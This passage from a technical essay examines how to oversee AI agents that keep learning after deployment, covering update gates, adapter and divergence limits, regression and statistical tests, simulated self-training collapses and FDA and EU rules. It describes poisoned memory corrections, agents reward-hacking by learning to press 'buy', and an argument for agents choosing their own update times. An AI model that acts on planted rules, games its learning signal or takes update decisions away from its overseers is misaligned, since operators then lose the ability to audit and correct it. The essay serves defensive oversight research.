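|---|---|---|---|
| ContextNest selector | Exact match on tags and document type | 1.0 | 0 of 50 |
| BM25 | Words shared with the question | 1.0 | 0 of 50 |
| Vector search with HNSW | Approximately nearest embeddings | 0.611 | 40 of 50 |

On the worst question, the vector search had a mean overlap of 0.210, so two runs typically shared about one document in three.

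However, the researchers configured this baseline themselves. They set HNSW to keep only four candidates as it searched, rebuilt the index every five repetitions with the documents shuffled, and rotated among the resulting indexes. They consider these conditions realistic, but the test mostly shows what can happen when an index changes. A search through one saved index should normally follow the same links each time, so an operator could avoid much of the variation by saving the index with the checkpoint. With only 1,060 documents, it would also be practical to compare the question with all of them.

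The selector's perfect score also depends on the design, because the researchers supplied tags for each question that picked out the one correct document. If a language model has to choose the tags, its choice may vary, which may change the result.

Perfectly repeatable retrieval can still return the wrong document. In another test, Sulpovar and colleagues used BM25 to search a folder that also contained superseded documents. For a question about the format of error messages, BM25 retrieved an archived standard, as it would every time on the same folder, and the model confidently gave the old answer.

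The model can also interpret the same note differently from one conversation to the next. Suppose the note allows refunds "under $50" without a receipt, and a customer returns a $48 lamp that cost $6 to ship. The model might count the shipping in one conversation and leave it out in another. Deterministic inference would give the same answer to exactly the same prompt, but two customers rarely write the same message. Code that compares the item price with $50 would leave out the shipping every time. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the model treats memory "as context, not enforced configuration", and that guaranteeing an action is blocked requires a hook, which is code that runs before the tool call.

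Stored outputs are enough to reconstruct past decisions. The log must contain the notes as written, the identifiers and versions of the notes the software retrieved, and the model's replies. ContextNest records each document version that an agent reads. But there is no stored output for a customer who writes tomorrow. If the shop wants two copies of the agent to treat that customer the same way, it needs repeatable retrieval, and for strict rules it needs code.

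### Deciding which lessons to keep

An update gate can rely on a person, as in ContextNest's stricter mode, where someone other than the author has to approve a document before agents can use it. A reviewer can judge whether a refund rule is fair, but reading every proposed note takes time. Sulpovar and colleagues' evidence that approval helps is weak. On 30 questions designed to expose outdated documents, the selector over approved documents led to 29 correct answers. BM25 led to 28 when it could also find old versions and 27 when it could not. The archived error-message standard shows that outdated documents are a real danger, but these totals don't show that approval reduced it.

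Held-out tests take fewer resources to repeat. Lin and colleagues examined them in EvoPathBench, a benchmark in which agents learn to trade in simulated markets. The agent's memory or skills change over five learning episodes, while the model, its tools and the program that runs them stay fixed. Before the first episode and after each one, they copy the memory and test the copy on episodes that cannot update it.

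One experiment compared open acceptance with safeguards that required improvement and checked for regressions. With the safeguards, the rate of harmful updates fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed improvements rose from 0% to 16.5%. Most of the protection came from accepting fewer updates, because the safeguards were no better at predicting which updates would help. Validation results agreed with later held-out results 56.9% of the time under open acceptance and 55.8% with safeguards.

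Generating more candidates made selection harder. When the agent proposed four candidates instead of one, the best candidate was better, but the gap between it and the one the gate selected was larger. Average performance under changed market conditions fell.

In *MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026), skills are instructions for managing memory, such as when to add or delete an entry. Every 100 training steps, a language model reviews difficult cases and makes up to three changes to the collection of skills. The software keeps a snapshot of the best-performing collection and returns to it if an update lowers performance. It stops early if repeated updates bring no improvement.

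Such a rollback guards only against harm that the score measures, so a skill that raises the score but leaks customer data would stay. The rollback also has to cover more than text in systems like MemSkill, which trains a small neural network to choose which skills to apply while keeping the language models fixed.

*Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), from the IT company Cognizant, describes a "deterministic learning harness" for agents that run a simulated amusement park. Before each episode, a group of language models proposes up to three rules, each with a condition that would confirm it and one that would refute it. After the episode, each rule becomes permanent, is dropped or stays on trial. A ledger records every verdict so that refuted rules don't return as new ideas. If an episode goes hopelessly wrong, ordinary code restores the files of the best plan so far.

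Cognizant reports one sequence of seven episodes, in which the reward rose from 12,121 in the first to 483,019 in the seventh. The reward fell from 331,642 in the fifth episode to 195,812 in the sixth, and the seventh started again from the fifth episode's plan. This rollback and the arithmetic checks are deterministic. However, language models still write the strategies and judge the trials against the log, and Cognizant calls such models non-deterministic. One sequence can't show how much of the rise would recur. Choosing the highest-scoring plan also favours lucky episodes, although testing each rule over a fixed period should reduce this.

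A gate can also require support from more than one episode before activating a rule. EvoPathBench includes Consolidated Memory, which has this requirement, and Single-Evidence Memory, which can activate a rule after one episode. Compared with an agent that didn't learn, Single-Evidence Memory scored 0.460 points lower on new tasks similar to those it had learned from, while Consolidated Memory scored 0.036 lower. The requirement seems to have prevented some bad lessons, but it didn't raise scores above those of the agent that didn't learn. It also slows adaptation when a rule changes, because the first case under the new rule isn't enough to activate it.

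### Whether learned rules last

A lesson that passes its gate may still be lost or become outdated. To test whether lessons survive, Lin and colleagues gave agents two episodes of one kind of market, then three of other kinds. They tested the original skill before and after those three.

The agent without memory had nothing to forget, yet its performance fell on 23.6% of paths. Any claim about forgetting has to account for this background variation. SkillOpt, which revises a skill document, declined slightly less often, on 20.8% of paths, but its average loss when it declined was 5.63 points, compared with 3.11 for the agent without memory. In the worst tenth of paths, the average loss was 12.67 points for SkillOpt and 7.46 for the agent without memory. SkillBoost, another skill method, improved on average during the unrelated episodes but declined on 21.3% of paths. An operator who looks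 only at the average could easily miss the few agents that have lost a skill.

To test how the agents handled outdated rules, Lin and colleagues gave them three episodes under one market relation and then two in which it had changed. After both new episodes, Single-Evidence Memory had adapted best on average, scoring 0.716 above the agent without memory, while Consolidated Memory scored 0.180 below that agent. This fits the expectation that waiting for agreement slows adaptation. However, no method's adaptation was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Two new episodes may be too few for a method that waits for agreement, and trading results are noisy, so an agent with clearer feedback might do better.

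SKILL.nb tests a different kind of change, in which the website is updated while the tasks stay the same. El Hattami and colleagues built up each system's memory on version 15 of GitLab, a website for managing software projects. They then froze the memory and tried the same 180 tasks on GitLab 18. ReasoningBank completed 70 tasks with its old memory and 90 when it started fresh, so the old memory made it perform worse. Its notes often relied on details of the old pages, such as the identifiers of buttons. SKILL.nb did about as well with its old skills (111 tasks) as when it started fresh (110), probably because the agent could fall back on written instructions when the old code failed.

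This fallback wouldn't help if the shop lowered its refund limit from $50 to $30. The old code would still run, the order page would look as expected, and the checks would pass. Somebody would have to tell the agent about the change, and the correction would have to replace the old rule everywhere the agent had stored it, including any skill that contained the number 50.

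## Limiting how far an update may change behaviour

A perfectly repeatable update can still change an agent's behaviour a great deal, as the fraudster's planted correction about receipts did. Even an update that hardly changes behaviour may be impossible to repeat because nobody recorded the seed.

The main ways to limit how much an update changes an agent are to train only a small adapter, bound how far the agent's action probabilities move, require the new version to keep the answers the old one got right, or accept the update only if it passes a statistical test.

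### Training only a small adapter

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and r is the rank. At rank 8, training changes 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W contains. The operator can remove the adapter to get the original model back exactly.

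An adapter's rank limits how many numbers training can change, but not how much those numbers can change the output. Doubling every number in the matrix B doubles the adapter's contribution without changing its rank. A very small adapter may also be enough to reverse a simple choice, such as whether to ask for a receipt.

Experiments on forgetting show that this limit is loose, because where the developer put the adapter mattered more than its rank. *GAIN* (2026) reports that an adapter on one of the attention matrices increased forgetting by 12.2% at rank 1, 11.7% at rank 8 and 13.3% at rank 16. Adapting all four attention matrices had a larger effect, with forgetting of 21.6% at rank 8 and 27.4% at rank 16.

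Theoretical results differ on how rank affects forgetting. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model that learns two tasks in turn, and finds that forgetting keeps growing with rank. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) instead attributes forgetting to the angle between the directions in which the two tasks change the weights. In that account, rank matters only when the directions are similar. An operator who doesn't know the next task can't easily use either result to choose a safe rank.

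Changing all of a model's weights doesn't have to cause widespread forgetting. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built by retraining every weight of Qwen3.5-397B, with tests for retained skills along the way. They claim to have almost eliminated forgetting. Their results support this on average, since the overall score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, but coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9 and a measure of robustness in their safety tests fell from 66.7 to 60.3.

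### Bounding the change in action probabilities

A more direct limit applies to the agent's policy, meaning the probability it gives each action in each situation. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced the usual constraint, which *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) states in this form:

E[KL(π_old, π_new)] ≤ δ

Here π_old is the policy before the update and π_new the policy after it. KL is the divergence that researchers also use to compare a generator with a trainer. In any one situation, it is the sum over all actions a of

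π_old(a) × log(π_old(a) / π_new(a))

The logarithm is natural, E is the average over the situations that the old policy encounters, and δ is a limit the developer chooses.

Suppose the limit δ is 0.01 and the refund agent checks the delivery company's tracking page in half of all cases. If an update raises that share to 57%, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.57) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.43), or 0.0099, which is just within the limit.

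Pinsker's inequality gives a general bound. It says that the probability of any action, or any set of actions, changes by at most √(KL/2). For a divergence of 0.01, this is √0.005, or about 0.07. (*Trust Region Policy Optimization* uses a looser version without the 2, which would give 0.1.)

Because the constraint limits only the average divergence, it can allow a large change in a rare situation. Suppose 1% of requests concern gift cards without a receipt, and the old agent refuses 99% of them. An update could cut that refusal rate to 35% and leave every other decision unchanged. The divergence for gift cards would be 0.99, but the average over all requests would be only 0.0099.

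Long tasks are a bigger problem because divergence adds up over decisions. With a limit of 0.01 per decision, the total over 100 decisions can reach 1, and the bound rises to √0.5, or about 0.71. After 200 decisions the bound is 1, so it no longer rules anything out.

Real changes can come close to this bound. Suppose the old agent never sends a refund to a different bank account, and the new one does so in 0.995% of decisions. The divergence per decision is −log(1 − 0.00995), or 0.01, so the update meets the limit. But over 100 decisions, the chance of at least one such payment rises from 0 to about 63%.

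The order of the two policies in the formula also matters. Pinsker's inequality gives the same bound in either order, but putting the new policy first restricts increases in the probability of very rare actions much more tightly. If the old agent had sent a refund to a different account once in a million decisions, raising that rate to 1% would give a divergence of about 0.08, eight times the limit. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a version of the constraint with the new policy first to train language models.

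Developers of these methods mainly want training to raise the reward reliably. The theory guarantees a minimum reward that depends on the largest divergence for any prompt, but the constraint used in practice limits only the average divergence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the classical bounds on the error in the training objective grow with the square of the text's length, so an answer ten times as long has a bound a hundred times as large. This makes the bounds useless for long tasks. They derive tighter bounds and drop whole sequences from training when any part has diverged too far.

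*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) also drops whole episodes, but it chooses them by the average change in probability across the sampled tokens. This applies the same standard to short and long episodes. However, the total divergence can still grow with the length of the episode while the average stays constant, which is a disadvantage for an overseer. Both methods filter the examples that the model learns from, so somebody still has to measure how the finished update changes the model's behaviour.

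The divergence between the original and the retrained model at least partly predicts how much the model will forget. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that divergence measured on the new task is a reliable predictor. But in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between divergence and lost performance on other tasks was only 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. Divergence therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in that loss, so a low value is weak evidence that other skills are intact.

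### Drift from the approved version

A limit on each update doesn't limit the total change over many updates. Suppose the approved version of the refund agent checks the tracking page in 50% of cases, and seven weekly updates change this to 43%, 37%, 31%, 25%, 20%, 15% and finally 11%. Each update stays below a divergence limit of 0.01 from the version before it, but the divergence between the last version and the approved one is 0.47, or 47 times that limit.

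An operator therefore needs a second comparison, between each proposed version and the one that people tested and approved:

E[KL(π_approved, π_new)] ≤ δ_total

The average should cover deliberately chosen situations, including rare and dangerous ones, because the agent's recent customers might include nobody with a gift card. The operator also has to keep a complete, working checkpoint of the approved version. Moving the reference point after every accepted update would again let small changes add up to a large one.

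This second limit will eventually block useful changes too, for example if consumer law changes and the agent has to handle most returns differently. The operator can then test the new agent thoroughly and approve it as the new reference version.

### Answers that an update makes wrong

Another approach looks at individual answers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studies image classifiers and defines a "negative flip" as a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Its training method pushes the new model to match the old one, with more weight on the examples that the old model classified correctly, so the new model can still depart from the old one's mistakes.

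Suppose the old refund agent handles 800 of 1,000 test cases correctly and the new one handles 840. The new agent might have fixed 40 mistakes and broken nothing. It might also have fixed 200 and broken 160, in which case the negative flip rate is 160/800, or 20%. Accuracy is 84% in both cases, but customers who relied on the old decisions would notice the difference.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured the negative flip rate in five updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, such as Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. They used six benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, yet the negative flip rate ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%.

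| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +8.2 points | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Programming (HumanEval) | +18.3 points | 25.4% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Harder mathematics (MATH) | +1.8 points | 55.2% |

Some of the flips in the multiple-choice tests are less serious because they come from guessing. The old model got some questions right by chance, and a new model would lose some of those answers the same way. Guessing explains little of the 55.2%, because those problems require a written solution. The updates were full product releases, so a small nightly update would probably break fewer answers.

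Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that could warn of a flip when the right answer is unknown. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparisons between the old and new models' probabilities helped most often with harder mathematics and code, but no signal was best in every case. They then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three trials, by 1.8 points. The benefit was limited because switching back also loses some of the new model's improvements.

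An operator can require an update to preserve correct answers by setting a maximum negative flip rate, which may be zero. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does this for a model that learns to decline unanswerable questions about images. The method can only keep or withhold each original answer, and it uses held-out images to set the threshold for withholding so that few correct answers are lost.

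For an agent, the equivalent is a regression test, a set of old cases that every new version must still handle correctly. It would catch the refund agent's new leniency about gift cards if the set included gift card cases. The shop also has to update the set whenever it changes a rule.

### Accepting an update only after a statistical test

An agent that passes every test in a finite set can still fail on other cases. Suppose the refund agent handles 300 independent test cases without a mistake. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing this. The test therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%, and a 1% rate would mean about 100 mistakes among 10,000 customers. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

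The calculation is valid only if the cases are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Testing 300 rewordings of one lamp return would show little about how the agent handles gift cards. Rerunning the same 300 cases on a deterministic agent would add no information, because the agent would give the same answers.

High-confidence policy improvement uses statistical confidence to decide whether to accept an update. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls a learning algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy performing below a set level is at most a chosen error rate. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a self-driving car adopts a candidate policy only if the lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance.

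Suppose the refund agent's current score is 80% and a candidate scores 85% on 100 test cases. The candidate's lower bound at 95% confidence is about 79%, so the gate rejects it. If the candidate scores 85% on 400 cases instead, the bound is about 82%, and the gate accepts it. The driving software calculates its bound by resampling the test data. The 2020 work calls such methods only "semi-safe" because they rely on an assumption that is reasonable but false.

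Repeated testing weakens the guarantee. If each test independently has a 5% chance of accepting a useless update, the chance of accepting at least one of 20 useless updates is 64%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides one error budget among all the updates. With a total budget of 5%, for example, an operator could allow 2.5% for the first update, 1.25% for the second and so on. If each test is valid, the chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement then stays below 5%, however many the agent proposes. But later updates need increasingly strong evidence to be accepted, and nothing guarantees that the agent will improve.

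An update can also change the cases the agent will face. If the refund agent becomes more lenient, word may spread and attract people with dubious claims, and a test on last month's customers would then overstate the agent's performance. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a procedure that corrects for such shifts and rejects an update when the evidence is inconclusive. The individual statistical methods are established, but the paper does not prove that combining them is safe when the agent itself proposes the changes.

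*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a gate, TRUST, that limits the expected share of bad updates among those it accepts. This is less demanding than limiting the chance of accepting even one bad update. An update counts as bad if it lowers the agent's true score by at least a set tolerance, which was 10 percentage points in the experiments.

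TRUST treats each test case as a bet against the candidate being bad. Its evidence starts at 1. With a bet of one tenth, a case that the candidate gets right and the current agent gets wrong multiplies the evidence by about 1.12. The factor is 1.01 if they do equally well and 0.9 if the candidate does worse. If the candidate is 10 points worse overall, these factors average 1, so the evidence reaches 100 with a probability of at most 1%. The experiments split an error budget of 30% evenly over 30 rounds, so the evidence required in the first round is 100.

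A language model can raise or lower each candidate's share of the budget, but only before the test, and the guarantee holds even if the model chooses badly. A further correction accounts for reusing test cases from round to round. The guarantee depends on this correction being large enough, and the researchers have no way to determine the right size from data.

The tests of TRUST used two language models and three benchmarks of questions and programming, with five runs of each combination. The agents revised their own prompts, memory and workflow, while the models' weights stayed fixed. A simple gate accepted every candidate with a higher validation score, but 45.59% of the updates it accepted brought no improvement on separate test cases. With TRUST, this fell to 2.78%. The average final gain was also slightly larger with TRUST, at 24.8 points compared with 23.6.

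In these experiments, one version of the stricter method of Wu and colleagues accepted no updates, and the other accepted three in 30 runs of 30 rounds each. TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the candidates that would have helped.

Like a limit on each update, TRUST's tolerance allows drift. Five accepted updates that each lower the score by 9 points would together lower it by 45, and none would count as bad. Nothing like this happened in the tests, where the average largest drop was at most 0.27 points in every setting. A separate test against the approved version would still be a sensible precaution, particularly for behaviour that the benchmark score doesn't measure, such as refusing harmful requests.

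Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate that always finishes running can accept every update that is an improvement and reject every one that isn't. Their proof uses programs that refer to the gate and behave in a way that makes its decision wrong. Statistical gates avoid this contradiction by allowing some errors and measuring improvement with a fixed score. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) raises the more practical concern that an agent may change its own learning process so much that the available data no longer support reliable conclusions about it.

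### Nightly learning in 127 simulated lives

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a small adapter is the main limit on an agent's learning. The agents were Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. They worked for simulated users by day, and each night a training run updated a rank-8 adapter using the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", which lasted between six days and a year.

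Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request. In the main comparison, the smaller model started at about 13 points out of 100, and only the judge differed between lives:

| Who judged the lessons | What the judge could see | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | The true outcome | 63.2 |
| A fixed rule | The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
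| The agent | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The agent | The same, and the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nobody, so no learning | Nothing | 14.2 |

The agents that judged themselves did well at first, averaging 55 on day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them, but by day 14 every one had fallen below its day-7 score. Five more agents that judged themselves with the user's words ran for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, were back at their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. An agent that learned from the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks.

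Kongsilp then tried four adapter designs on agents that judged themselves and also heard the user. The first kept learning throughout, as in the other experiments. The second learned at a rate that halved every four days. The third froze the adapter every two days and added a new one, and the fourth did the same with adapters that shrank from rank 8 to rank 1. All four groups scored 46 to 53 on day 7 and fell to 26 to 38 by day 14.

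The adapters limited how the model stored its lessons but not which lessons it learned, so they didn't prevent the decline. Before any learning, the agents bought something in only 19% of test tasks. After learning with the true outcome as judge, they did so in 99%. The quality of their purchases hardly changed, so they had mostly learned to press the "buy" button. Agents that collapsed bought something in only 4% of tasks. Even a very small adapter can probably store a habit this simple, whether it is buying or not buying. Freezing the older adapters preserves old lessons, but some of those came from failures, and a new adapter can still override the good ones.

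A separate judge, another small model that the agent couldn't change, worked better, but only when it interpreted users' reactions correctly. It saw the user's request and reaction but not the result. The judge's second version mistook polite farewells for approval. When one customer thanked the agent for trying but left without the shoes he wanted, the judge gave the failed attempt the top score. Three of five agents learned from such attempts on the first night, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3 points the next day and never recovered.

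The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five agents scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the scores of agents that learned from the true outcome. These four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although only 2% to 10% of their lessons came from failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline. They lost roughly one point a night, which an exam of 50 tasks could hardly detect. A gate that compared each night's agent only with the previous night's would probably have let most of these updates through, while a comparison with the day-14 agent would have caught the decline well before day 60.

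Reading the user correctly isn't enough when the user can't see the result. Kongsilp also tested the third version in τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation where the customer can't see the company's database. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for cancellations and changes that it had got wrong, and 80% of the lessons came from failed attempts. The larger agents' success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. The success rate of agents that learned from the true outcome also fell, from 23% to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of their lessons were about airlines and few were about the other kinds of work.

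Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop lives, agents with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (correlation −0.81). The correlation was −0.61 when lives in which the agent learned from the true outcome were excluded. Kongsilp acknowledges that the relationship is partly circular, since an agent that has already collapsed has only failed attempts to offer as lessons. Among agents that judged themselves, the share of failures was only weakly related to the final score.

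The first night gives better evidence, because all the agents started at about the same level. Of 20 agents with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3 points. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher.

The experiments used small models and simulated users, and larger models may be better at judging themselves. The comparison with the true outcome also isn't entirely fair, because agents with other judges retried failed attempts and trained on the results. Exact replay would have reproduced the collapses without preventing them.

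### Changes authorised in advance

Some laws on products that change after approval let a regulator or assessor approve certain changes in advance. The two examples below show what legislators have asked of systems that learn, though probably neither would cover the furniture shop's refund agent.

In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing a device. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new submission.

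The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which first appeared in final form in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, which covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
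- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

For example, a plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, as long as the new version still finds a set share of strokes in a separate test. A switch to detecting tumours would change the intended use and require a new submission. The guidance covers both automatic changes by the software and changes that people make. It also guards against drift when another maker seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan. The comparison must use the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan.

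The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also describe there how the system will continue to comply.

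Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must also take measures against any loops that remain. A refund agent that learned from polite but mistaken customers would be an example. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

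These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

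Neither the FDA's framework nor the AI Act requires determinism. The FDA's guidance calls for a defined retraining process and tests with set criteria, so a manufacturer could retrain with ordinary, nondeterministic kernels and release whichever version passes. The AI Act requires consistent accuracy and robustness, which two models with different weights could both provide.

The required logs may also not be enough to re-run the learning. Article 12 covers events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, and it doesn't mention random seeds, the order of training examples or optimizer state. If a provider kept its logs for only six months, an auditor trying to repeat a year of learning would lack the first half of the record and would need a checkpoint from the middle of the year to start from.

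## What the restrictions cost in adaptation

Oversight usually slows an agent's learning, but determinism directly causes only one of the four separate effects involved, slower computation. The other three are delayed updates, smaller updates and loss of randomness.

The slowdown from fixed-order computation ranges from "minimal", by the DeepSeek developers' account, to almost sevenfold for OPEN-1B.

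Most of the delay in updating an agent comes from testing. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that improves the prompt of a conversational product. It analyses users' conversations and proposes up to three new prompts, which takes about an hour and costs $66 on average. After a clinical review, the operators test the new prompts on real users for about 48 hours, long enough to see who comes back the next day. LMSYS found that deterministic inference slowed SGLang by 34% on average. If it slowed the one-hour analysis by the same amount, the whole cycle would take less than 1% longer.

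Updates get smaller when the operator limits how far behaviour may move, which repeatability doesn't require.

An agent loses its randomness only if the operator bans random draws. Draws from a recorded seed can be just as varied as unrecorded ones and can still be reproduced exactly. However, anyone who has the seed can predict the draws, which is a problem if somebody profits from knowing what the agent will do next.

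### The argument for learning that never stops

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. Their argument has four premises:

1. The agent still receives a reliable reward signal in use, such as accepted suggestions or completed rides.
2. The world is too complex for the agent to master before release, so no policy within its reach is best in every situation.
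3. The situations it faces keep changing after release.
4. Under these conditions, a learner that keeps adjusting to the signal does better than one that settles on a fixed policy.

They name four sources of change for the third premise. An agent's own actions alter what it faces next, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. The environment also changes for unrelated reasons, such as the seasons, wear on a machine or a new regulation. Goals change when the operator wants something different, as when the furniture shop lowers its refund limit. Some situations are also new to the agent, including rare disasters that it treats as impossible.

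The argument doesn't apply to every agent. Behdin and colleagues exempt a checkers program that has provably solved the game, because more learning can't improve it. They also exempt agents without a trustworthy reward signal. These could include many language-model agents, since grateful customers often misled the agents in Kongsilp's simulations.

The evidence for the fourth premise comes partly from small experiments. In one, a simulated pendulum's joint slowly rusts. A fixed policy eventually fails, while a learner that keeps adapting maintains its performance. This shows that a fixed policy can go out of date, but not how often an agent needs to update. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate form of continual learning. They object mainly to people deciding when it happens, because an agent might find better times to update, particularly in areas that people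 understand poorly, such as exploring other planets.

An agent that chooses its own update times is harder for an overseer to test. Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy, which would help. But they also advise operators to treat checkpoints "as evolving rather than versioned artifacts", and an auditor needs fixed versions to start from. The four premises don't require giving up fixed versions, since an agent could learn after every conversation and still save numbered states.

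The conclusion also depends on how the operator defines "best". Faster learning will often be better if the operator looks only at reward, but a slower learner may be better if the operator also penalizes mistakes that a test would have caught.

### What Cursor and Lyft compared

Cursor Tab and Lyft are the two main commercial examples in this argument, and the figures for both come from the companies themselves.

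Cursor Tab, the tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

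Because this training is on-policy, Cursor has to release a new checkpoint and gather data from it before each training step, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A delay is a bigger problem here than for a learner that can train on old records.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but saw fewer that they didn't want.

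That is a real improvement, but it was measured against the previous Tab model, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of continuing to learn. To measure that, Cursor would have to freeze a copy of the new model and see how far it fell behind the version that kept learning. Acceptance can also rise without the model learning from live users. GitHub refined its model for suggesting edits by reinforcement learning against a purpose-built grader. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new code-completion model, and warns that focusing too much on this rate can favour short, simple suggestions.

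Lyft's system learns something much simpler than a language model does. It estimates how much a free driver at each place and time can expect to earn in the next few hours. Suppose the estimate is $225 for Oakland at 7 am and $200 for San Francisco when the driver would arrive, and a driver takes a $45 fare from Oakland to San Francisco. The trip is worth 45 + 200 = $245, or $20 more than the Oakland estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, that estimate rises by $2 to $227. The real formula also discounts later earnings. Every few seconds, Lyft matches drivers to riders using the current estimates and then updates them with the results.

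*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft tested this in 2021. Lyft switched whole regions back and forth between the old and new algorithms, because giving only half its riders better matches would have moved drivers around for the other half too. With the new algorithm, requests for which no driver was available fell by 13%, cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate that these gains added more than $30 million a year in revenue.

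The control was the old algorithm, which didn't look ahead in this way. The new algorithm both looked ahead and learned in real time, so the test can't separate the two benefits. Earlier systems at other companies calculated drivers' values from past data and left them fixed for up to a week, and Lyft might have gained much of the $30 million with such a system. Azagirre and colleagues show that drivers' values in Miami rose above the previous week's around New Year's Eve, which a weekly calculation would have missed, but they don't estimate how much revenue came from responding to the rise.

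Real-time learning also made Lyft harder to manage. Sébastien Martin, who worked on the project, explains in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023) that the pricing team's experiments are hard to interpret if the matching algorithm is changing itself at the same time. Azagirre and colleagues rejected deep neural networks for matching because the networks weren't transparent enough for such a critical system.

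### Newer systems that learn from their users

A test at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, comes closer to measuring the benefit of updating. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests searches to shoppers. Each day, a second model learns from the latest clicks, and the language model is then trained to suggest searches that the second model predicts shoppers will click. In a ten-day test on live users, the click-through rate was consistently higher with daily training than without it. This is good evidence that the updates helped, although the test was short and measured something close to what the training rewarded.

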